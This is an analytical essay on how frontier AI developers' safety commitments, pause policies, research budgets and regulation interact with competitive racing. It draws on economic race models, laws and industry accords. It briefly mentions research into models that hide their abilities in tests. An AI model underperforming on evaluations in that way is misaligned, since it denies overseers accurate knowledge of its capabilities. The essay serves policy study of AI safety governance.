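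The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can get the same help from another. But the clause would let OpenAI relax its safeguards even while leading, if a trailing developer had released a dangerous model with weak ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and in 2026 it mostly tightened its safeguards. The clause may not last. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole document. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer practices as still in progress.

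Google and Meta have used related wording. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. In a framework published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold, which it reserved for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique, and the promise would not apply. Meta has since dropped the promise.

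### A pause that needs a lead

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which makes the duty to pause depend on what competitors are doing.

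The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main duties to delay begin only when the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. Its duty then depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
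| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor that is close or ahead and lacks strong protections, or too little evidence to tell | No duty to delay |

Anthropic can therefore be required by its own promise to delay even when it is behind, but only if all relevant competitors are careful. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any clearly better protection that it could copy at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay while doing so.

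A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. These duties could soon matter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which concerns capabilities as a whole and uses a stricter baseline.

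Anthropic does not define a "significant lead", and it may rarely have one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was announcing that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Epoch estimates progress of 14 points a year on its index, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points.

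Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, not a requirement of the policy. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause in any circumstances. The pause came with more safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety, though some may work on security or safeguards rather than research. Anthropic was also first on the Intelligence Index at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do in third place.

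### Does safety research need a place at the front?

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer can make the world less safe by stopping alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and responsible ones would "lose their ability to do safety research". Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second justification: the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly pause.

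A developer that falls behind could no longer study the failures that appear only in the strongest models. It would probably also have less money for research, and governments and rivals might pay less attention to its findings. OpenAI made a similar case when it was the leader, writing in its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had "come from working with our most capable models".

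Google DeepMind and Anthropic published more safety papers than OpenAI that year while trailing it, which does not fit the argument well. Chen and colleagues' agents also did useful work on small public models. But neither company was far behind OpenAI, and the agents' second experiment needed an unreleased model from a leading developer. Some safety research therefore seems to need a model near the front, though not necessarily the best one.

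Anthropic's argument also becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts, and it is a weak objection to a pause of a few months. If a developer stops training new models for six months, its researchers can still study its existing ones, and they miss only the failures that first appear in newer models. After two years they would be missing much more, and customers might have left.

Access for outside researchers weakens the argument further. If they can study a leading developer's strongest models from inside the company, as OpenAI's new programme partly allows, they don't need to work for a company that builds its own. But developers currently decide how much outsiders may see and publish, so this access only partly replaces working for a developer.

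A developer could also use the argument to defend putting every spare dollar into capabilities, on the grounds that a better model will help its safety researchers later. That defence is credible only if the developer then does more safety research. OpenAI accepted something like this in the same 2023 post, where it called for safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, but it did not tie the principle to a budget.

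### Two developers waiting for each other

The AI Safety Index reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Another objection is that if every developer makes its duties depend on its rivals, perhaps none will have to stop.

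Suppose developers A and B each promise to delay a dangerous model only while they lead the other by more than three months. A finishes its model and needs five more months to make it safe:

1. If B is two months behind, A has no duty to delay. B has none either, because it isn't in the lead. Both can release unsafe models without breaking a promise.
2. If B is six months behind, A has to delay. After three months its lead has shrunk to three months, and its duty ends with two months of safety work left.
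3. Only if B is at least eight months behind does the promise cover all five months.

B can also shorten A's delay by speeding up, or just by convincing A that it has.

The objection is less convincing against a promise to be as careful as one's rivals, like the one in the second row of Anthropic's table. If A and B both make that promise, both have to stay careful when each can see that the other is careful, but neither has to do anything when neither has good evidence about the other.

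Developers know little about each other's precautions. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI similarly complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

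OpenAI's adjustment clause fails in a different way. Suppose developers A and B both adopt it, and both have safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests. Neither can relax them first, because each has to wait for the other to do so. Then developer C, which has promised nothing, releases an equally dangerous model that blocks only 20%. A and B could now each lower their own rate to just above 20%, if they judged that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. The least careful developer would then have set the minimum for everyone, which is close to the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

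Anthropic could argue that its old promise was not much stronger, because a company isn't firmly bound by an unconditional promise that it can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep. A narrower promise that it keeps could also do more good. But Anthropic lost some credibility when it publicly withdrew the old promise. Under the new policy, it may be able to go ahead without withdrawing anything, by concluding that its lead is no longer significant. It must still explain its decision, and if it justifies going ahead with a high-risk model largely by pointing to its competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

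### What the texts promise about research

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic texts sets a minimum for safety research, in money, staff or computing power. Their promises about research don't depend on the developer's position, but they are too loose to prevent a cut:

| Text | Promise about research | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and encourage others to use it | Cut the budget, since the charter gives no amount or deadline |
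| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Study several less understood dangers, such as models that hide their abilities in tests, and share summaries where feasible | Do this with a much smaller team |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish goals for alignment, security and safeguards, and report on progress | Lower the goals, if it discloses the change |

Anthropic's public goals come closest to protecting research. They include ambitious security projects and using interpretability to check its alignment tests. Anthropic says the goals aren't "hard commitments", but that it will try not to lower them merely because it can't meet them. If it ran short of money and scaled back its research plans, outsiders might find out from its reports, which must cover missed goals. But the goals describe results rather than spending, so a cut that didn't affect a listed goal could go unreported.

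OpenAI links investment in safety research to the capability of its own models. It says that by the time a model is as useful to each of its researchers as a capable mid-career assistant, OpenAI will need to have made "significant progress" on large-scale investments in safety research, operations and security. But this statement is part of its description of the risk, and the only safeguard it requires at that point is better security. A developer that fell behind would reach that level of capability later, so it could delay the investment without contradicting the text.

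A developer that falls behind could close most of its safety research group and still keep nearly every promise about pauses and safeguards. A promise to give safety research a specific amount of resources would be easier to check, but the developer would not necessarily keep it. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power and by most accounts did not deliver it, even though the company was ahead of its competitors at the time.

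## Requiring every developer to do safety work

A developer that falls behind can rewrite its safety promises or decide that they no longer apply. A law or binding agreement could set requirements for every developer. The most direct requirement would be a minimum share of resources for safety work, but the laws passed so far mostly require precautions and disclosure. Some people in the industry would rather reduce the competitive pressure by getting developers to slow down together.

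### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers, makes the best-known proposal for a minimum. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The proposal is an appeal, not a draft law, and includes no way to check a company's figures.

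The proposed third covers more than safety research. It includes interpretability and better tests for dangerous abilities, but also work to reduce bias and tools to defend society against misuse. A developer could spend much of the money on ordinary precautions for its own products and still claim to have met the target.

Even with this broad definition, a third would be a big increase for most developers. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, so it would have to multiply that share by more than five.

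Later proposals set the minimum in computing power instead of money. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team was a voluntary example. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a more recent plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The plan would reserve minimum shares of each developer's computing power for customers and for "transparent" safety research. Transparency matters most for trailing developers, because their research does the public little good unless a leader can use it.

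Requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their research budget on safety would do more to prevent safety cuts at a developer that is trying to catch up than at one that has given up. Suppose a developer spends $900 million a year on research, including the required $300 million on safety. If it tries to catch up by adding $450 million for capabilities, it must also add $225 million for safety. But if it gives up and halves its research budget, it can halve its safety spending to $150 million and still comply. Regulators could prevent this by basing the minimum on the developer's average budget over several years, but that requirement would be hardest to meet for a company that was running out of money.

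### Relabelling

A developer could also reach the minimum by changing what it calls safety research. Suppose that of the same $900 million, $60 million goes to work plainly about safety, $600 million to work plainly about capabilities, and $240 million to projects that serve both, such as training from human feedback. If the developer counts the mixed projects as capability work, as Anthropic did in its estimate, its safety share is 6.7%. Counting them as safety research raises the share to exactly a third, which meets the minimum without any change to the research itself.

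The size of the budget is also debatable. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, using figures from The Information, which also reported that the company spent $4.1 billion training models. A third of total expenses is $3.2 billion, and a third of training spending is $1.4 billion. Epoch could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, so an outsider could not work out the research budget from these numbers.

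Computing power is easier to measure than money, but what it is used for is no easier to establish. According to Gan, cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic has told investors that it plans its computing power as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor would therefore first have to make the company keep records that it doesn't keep now.

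Publications are a poor substitute for such records. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's published output, but its author cautions that the share of safety research may not have changed, because Anthropic's capability teams may have begun to publish more. A regulator that relied on publications could penalise a developer for publishing more of its other work.

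An agreed definition of safety research, applied by an outside auditor, would make it harder for developers to relabel other work. The auditor could, for example, count mixed projects at half their cost, or count research only once the developer had published it. But halving would be arbitrary, and a publication rule would discourage research that is dangerous to publish, such as work on how attackers get around a misuse filter.

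### What racing developers do with a minimum

Even a minimum that developers meet honestly might reduce risk less than it appears to, because they can respond by racing harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical developers that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Their race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each developer puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With this split, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

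These figures are outputs of an illustrative model, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed the starting shares. He set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to put 50% into capability research. He also reports results for a 25% chance of catastrophe.

The model measures risk by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly danger over the whole race. A developer slows down by a month only if that reduces cumulative hazard by enough to make up for what it loses:

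1. A month's delay makes the developer's eventual profits worth 0.25% less, because it receives them later.
2. A catastrophe hurts all three developers, but each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry. The reduction in hazard therefore has to be three times as large, or 0.75%.
3. A developer that arrives later is also less likely to win the main commercial prize. This raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3%.

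If one rule set the same pace for every developer, one of them would still win the prize, and the industry as a whole would take the full hazard into account. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the hazard by just 0.25%.

Gan then forces every developer to devote more computing power to safety:

| Required safety share | Capability share that racing developers choose | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance if a common rule also sets the capability share |
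|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A 25% minimum lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. Gan's equations imply that the chance would have fallen to about 46% had developers kept their capability share at 50%, so racing harder cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. The minimum still helps a good deal, but much less than a limit on speed.

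In the last row, developers have taken all their computing power away from customers. They can do this because the model leaves out revenue earned during the race. A real developer with a large business would probably not go that far, so the model may exaggerate the response for leaders. A trailing developer with few customers has less to lose and might come closer to doing so.

How developers respond also depends on how a law defines the minimum. If a developer uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 50% for capabilities, safety makes up a third of its research, the share Bengio and Hinton's group proposed. If it then raises capabilities to 75%, safety falls to a quarter of its research. A law requiring safety to be a third of research would rule this out, because the developer would need another 37.5% of its computing power for safety and has only 25% left. It could put at most two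 thirds into capabilities, so a minimum defined as a share of research also limits racing somewhat.

Because the three developers are identical, the model doesn't directly show how a trailing developer would respond, but its formula for the prize gives some idea. Each month's head start raises a developer's odds against a rival, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer a year behind both rivals would have about a 17% chance of the prize. Arriving one month earlier would raise its expected payoff by about 2.1%, compared with 2.5% if all three were level. In this model, falling a year behind only slightly reduces the temptation to race, whereas in some earlier race models a developer that far behind gives up.

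### Where the computing power comes from

A developer can meet a minimum requirement for safety work by taking computing power from its customers or from capability research. Gan's other paper compares these options for a single regulated developer. New models arrive on schedule if the computing power comes from customers, but later if it comes from capability research. The delay also allows more time for safety research. Cutting capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% delays the end of the race by 4.1 months.

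The better source of computing power for extra safety research depends on how much customers could use once the race is over. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers hurts them less if they could eventually use more than about 63.5% of the total. Otherwise, capability research should contribute as well. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, Gan concludes that the computing power for extra safety research should come from capability research.

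Requiring every developer to spend a minimum share of its resources on safety may set back a trailing developer more than a leader. A trailing developer with few customers can't divert many resources from serving them, so the minimum would mostly slow its attempt to catch up. A leader with a large business could meet the same minimum by serving slightly fewer people.

The model also assumes diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% speeds it up by 62%. A regulator can choose a fixed share without knowing exactly how productive safety research will be, because a wrong guess does little harm in Gan's tests, except when safety research also advances capabilities. This is the same overlap that makes relabelling easy.

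### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its main duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

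These are duties to disclose and to take the precautions that the developer has set for itself. A developer could close its safety research group without breaking the law unless its framework promised to keep one. Even then, it could change the framework and publish its reasons, which might at least alert the public to the cut.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require safety research either. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, with the same revenue threshold, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A duty to disclose risks or submit to an audit protects research only if it specifies how much research a developer must do. The same test applies to Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on advanced AI.

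The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, whatever their revenue. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Their tests must reflect the state of the art, so the required precautions should improve as research does. But a developer can meet this standard with other people's research and has no duty to contribute any.

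A developer can trail its rivals and still exceed the American revenue thresholds. Meta's revenue is well above $500 million, and xAI's counts together with that of its parent, SpaceX. But an independent start-up could fall below that amount and escape the main duties, even with a powerful model.

Thresholds based on training computation can also miss strong models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it reported used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and about 3% of California's. Yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. The European Commission can add a model below its threshold to the list, but this does not happen automatically.

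This gap tends to widen for developers that follow others. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 4 × 10²⁵ a year later, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ two years later. A trailing developer could therefore match the abilities of a model that brought a leader under the law without being covered itself.

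A threshold based on spending would catch some of these developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate companies rather than individual models, with duties that might begin at a certain level of annual spending on AI research or computing power. This would cover a rich company that was trying to catch up, even if its models were weak. Regulators could also look at the company's research as a whole, which is difficult under a law about individual models. But a struggling developer could drop below the threshold by cutting its research budget, just when it was most likely to taper its safety work.

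Laws could also encourage research without setting a minimum. Bengio and Hinton's group proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. A developer that didn't know how to control its model would then have to find a method or keep the model off the market. The requirement would probably lead to more research by leaders than by trailing developers, because weaker models are easier to show to be safe and a trailing developer could often reuse a leader's argument.

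### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
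4. An independent committee of its board.

The accord covers two trailing developers, Meta and xAI, on the same terms as the leaders. This is useful because xAI in particular has disclosed little about its safety staff. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the results of their audits. It also leaves out Mistral and the Chinese developers.

The agreement also concerns precautions. Its signatories did not agree to spend any particular amount on safety research or to slow down. Gan therefore predicts that it won't slow the race, although better audits could still make each AI model safer. This prediction follows directly from his model of the race, which assumes that only a change in the rewards for speed can affect speed. It would be wrong if, for example, auditors found problems that took months to fix and companies chose to wait.

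The outside auditors could still help protect safety research if the companies let them. They will already be examining internal controls, so they could also check how a developer divides its staff and computing power. The signatories raised the possibility of making the four layers law, and lawmakers who did so could add this check.

### When rivals can agree to slow down

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a verifiable worldwide pause, according to The Decoder. In July, 1,386 employees of advanced AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei argued for slowing down to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

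In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without government help. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, which is slower than 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

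Suppose that safety advances at half the maximum speed. A company's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress at full speed reduces that rate by 1. These are invented units. Suppose also that the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Two comparisons then determine what happens:

1. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep to the speed of safety, profits grow at 0.5. Racing together therefore gains 0.5, and if the disaster rate is lower than that, no agreement to go slowly will last.
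2. If one company slows down while its rival races, its profit growth falls from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. If the disaster rate is higher than 1, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never does.

Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last. Both companies would prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. Askell and colleagues described the same trust problem, which public commitments or outside inspection could help solve.

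Faster safety research makes an agreement to slow down easier to sustain. If safety advances at 0.6 of the maximum speed instead of 0.5, the two limits fall to 0.4 and 0.8. With a disaster rate of 0.45, the companies could then agree to slow down instead of racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. But if trailing developers contribute to safety progress and then cut their safety research, an agreement among the leaders could become slightly less likely to hold.

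Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Companies usually develop a model internally for some time before rivals can see it. If that period lasts six months, a company could secretly race while its rival kept to half speed, and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival could then start racing too, but it would not close the gap. When the danger is in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside companies.

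The model has only two companies, and both can see exactly how far safety has advanced, whereas in reality there are more developers and they disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are. In Gan's race model, developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum allowed, when there are four. A pacing agreement among the three leaders could therefore fail if a developer just behind them stayed out.

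Restraint by a single developer helps even less. In Gan's three-developer model, when one developer slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals cut their capability share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three.

### What a slower pace means for the developer behind

An agreement to slow down could help a trailing developer catch up or keep it behind, depending on what the agreement limits. Fudenberg and Koh's version limits only the leader until the trailing company, still racing, draws level. Both then go slowly. A company that starts behind by six months of full-speed progress catches up in a year if the leader continues at half speed, or in six months if the leader stops.

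The trailing company has a reason to race even though it supports restraint, because if it moved slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide to race on instead. The leader will also refuse to wait if it is already so far ahead of safety that waiting would be too damaging or dangerous. This kind of agreement therefore suits a close follower better than one that is years behind.

A trailing company with a slightly weaker AI system and hardly any precautions could cause more harm than the leader, so it would need to meet the same safety standards while it caught up. This risk is missing from the model, where a trailing company that races adds no danger because only the most advanced system can cause a disaster.

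Gan's common rule instead makes every developer put the same share of computing power into capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, the best share in the model would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%. A developer that started behind would have little chance of overtaking anyone. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

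Such a rule would free a great deal of computing power. Developers usually commit to buying computing power years in advance, so in the short run they would have to pay for it anyway. A leader could use the freed capacity to serve more customers, but a trailing developer with few customers might have nothing more profitable to do with its spare chips than safety research, which would then cost it little beyond salaries.

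A developer required to do safety work might not be able to pay its safety researchers for long. If an agreement removed an independent developer's chance of taking the lead, many of its investors would probably leave. The developer would still owe money for its chips but would have no better model to sell, and research would be among the easiest costs to cut. A division of a rich company would be safer if its parent still wanted an AI business that could not take the lead.

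An agreement could make up for this by sharing the leaders' knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about the project's plan, which combines a verified slowdown by the United States and China with very open research and wide access to AI. A trailing developer would lose its chance of pulling ahead but would get the leaders' methods for free. In Gan's model, publishing all capability research immediately would by itself slow developers to the pace that a common rule would set, because nobody could gain a lead. But real companies would publish late or keep their best findings secret, and any delay would restore some of the incentive to race.

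Companies would also have to comply with competition law. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop products. An agreement among leading companies to slow development would be harder to defend, especially if trailing developers had no part in writing it and complained that it kept them behind.

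## Sharing the cost: public money, joint research and compulsory insurance

A legal minimum would make each developer pay for research that mostly benefits others. Governments, rivals or insurers could instead pay part of the cost. In the earlier invented example, a safety method that costs $10 million is worth only $2.5 million to a developer with 5% of sales. If all developers split the cost in proportion to their sales, that developer pays $500,000 and gains more than it pays, as do the others.

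Even if developers shared the cost of the method, together they would pay no more than the $50 million it is worth to the industry, although society would gain $250 million. If the method cost $100 million, someone would have to pay on the public's behalf.

### Cheaper computing power

A government or cloud provider could help a struggling developer by selling it computing power at a discount. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers would use that computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the developers' total performance. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

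Two formulas connect computing power to performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *B* · *P*ᵝ, where *P* is the computing power spent on performance and *B* is the developer's productivity. Safety is *s* = *A* · *S*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ, where *S* is the computing power spent on safety and *A* is how productive safety work is. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

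Suppose a price cut leads every developer to double its computing power for both purposes, and that *α* and *β* are both 0.5:

1. If *θ* is 2, safety falls by 29%. A developer that started at 4 drops to about 2.8, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80% to 74%.
2. If *θ* is 0.5, safety rises by 19%, and the same developer's chance improves to 83%.

For identical developers, more expensive computing power therefore reduces risk only when *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example. Above that level, performance creates new dangers faster than a matching increase in safety work can remove them. Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much less about how computing power improves safety than about how it improves performance.

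A discount for one developer also changes how close the race is. Suppose developer A gets twice as much performance as developer B from the same computing power. If both use the same amount, A has a 67% chance of winning. If B's price halves and it buys twice as much, A's chance falls to 59%. If A gets the discount instead, its chance rises to 74%. (This holds each developer's budget and its division between safety and performance constant.)

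Helping B makes the race closer, which gives both developers more reason to cut safety. Helping A relieves some of the pressure on it, so it can be more careful. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that aid to the more productive developer is better when safety and performance conflict strongly. If the conflict is very strong, giving no discount is better still.

The case for helping B is strongest when the conflict is weak and either developer could cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and a discount for A would push B to neglect safety to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, aid to A is better unless safety becomes much easier to achieve as performance rises.

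A large enough discount for either developer would make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer could spend freely on safety once its rival could no longer compete. Enormous aid to a trailing developer would therefore do good even where moderate aid would do harm. This result assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win, which is doubtful for a company with customers.

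Concern about safety is not enough reason to subsidise a developer. In the version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help a developer that thinks safety is expensive than one that thinks it is trivially easy, but only if their beliefs differ greatly. When developers differ instead in how bad a disaster would be for them, it is often better to help the less worried one, because the more worried one will give up less safety to compete and so needs the help less.

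### How many developers to support

The effect of aid depends on the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed. AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

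In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Harris is the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

Giving each firm extra resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. The risk falls when there are few firms, because they can use the resources for safety as well as speed, but it rises above a critical number of firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

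This weakens a trailing developer's case for public support. Aid that saves it from bankruptcy keeps one more competitor in the race, and when there are already many competitors, the extra resources add to the danger. A merger with a leader could reduce the risk, and would do little damage to safety research if the leader kept the trailing developer's safety researchers. But the model's result about resources concerns every firm's budget, so it doesn't directly show what happens when only the weakest firm gets help. It is also hard to tell whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

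Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could encourage private competitors to be more careful. A government could perhaps start one without adding a competitor by hiring the staff and renting the computing power of a developer that was giving up.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, no developer can use another's safety discoveries. The model therefore supports a case against general discounts for trailing developers, but it is little help in judging whether to pay them for research that everyone can use. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts that depend on a promised level of safety. Discounts could also be limited to published safety research, though a developer could use such a discount to free its own computing power for work on capabilities.

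### Tax credits

Governments could also subsidise safety research through the tax system. In an article summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel call current investment in safety "anemic" and argue that tax policy could become a powerful tool for making AI safer.

In the earlier example, the developer with 5% of sales would need a 75% credit before it had any reason to develop the $10 million method. The government would pay $7.5 million for a method worth $250 million to society. But the developer with 40% of sales would have paid for the method anyway, so giving it the same credit would cost $7.5 million and produce no extra research.

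A trailing developer might get nothing from an ordinary tax credit, because a company that makes losses usually owes little or no profit tax. The credit would help it only if the government paid it in cash. The tax office would also have to decide what counts as safety research, and developers could relabel mixed projects as safety research, as they could under a minimum safety share.

Taxes on dangerous behaviour are the other option. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Han and colleagues, which found that penalties for unsafe development and rewards for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only penalties can hold back useful innovation too much. If a developer is already short of money, a penalty would also leave it with less to spend on research.

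### Public grants and pooled funds

Grants pay for research directly, whoever does it. The largest public programme with published figures here is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched in 2025. According to the UK government, it offers research grants, cloud computing access and venture funding for start-ups. The AI Security Institute puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders also joined.

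The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and made 60 awards, so roughly one applicant in 13 succeeded. Some of the others presumably had weak ideas, but money still seems to have been scarcer than researchers willing to do the work. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per grant, and the average is about £450,000. That would pay one experienced researcher for about two years at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues' human participants earned. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced plans for a second round that summer.

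These sums are small beside developers' budgets. GovConExec, which covers government contracting, values the fund at more than $36.3 million. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 by Epoch's estimate, so the fund would have covered its expenses for about a day and a half. At the same exchange rate, OpenAI's contribution is about $7.5 million, or roughly three hours of revenue at its reported rate at the end of 2025.

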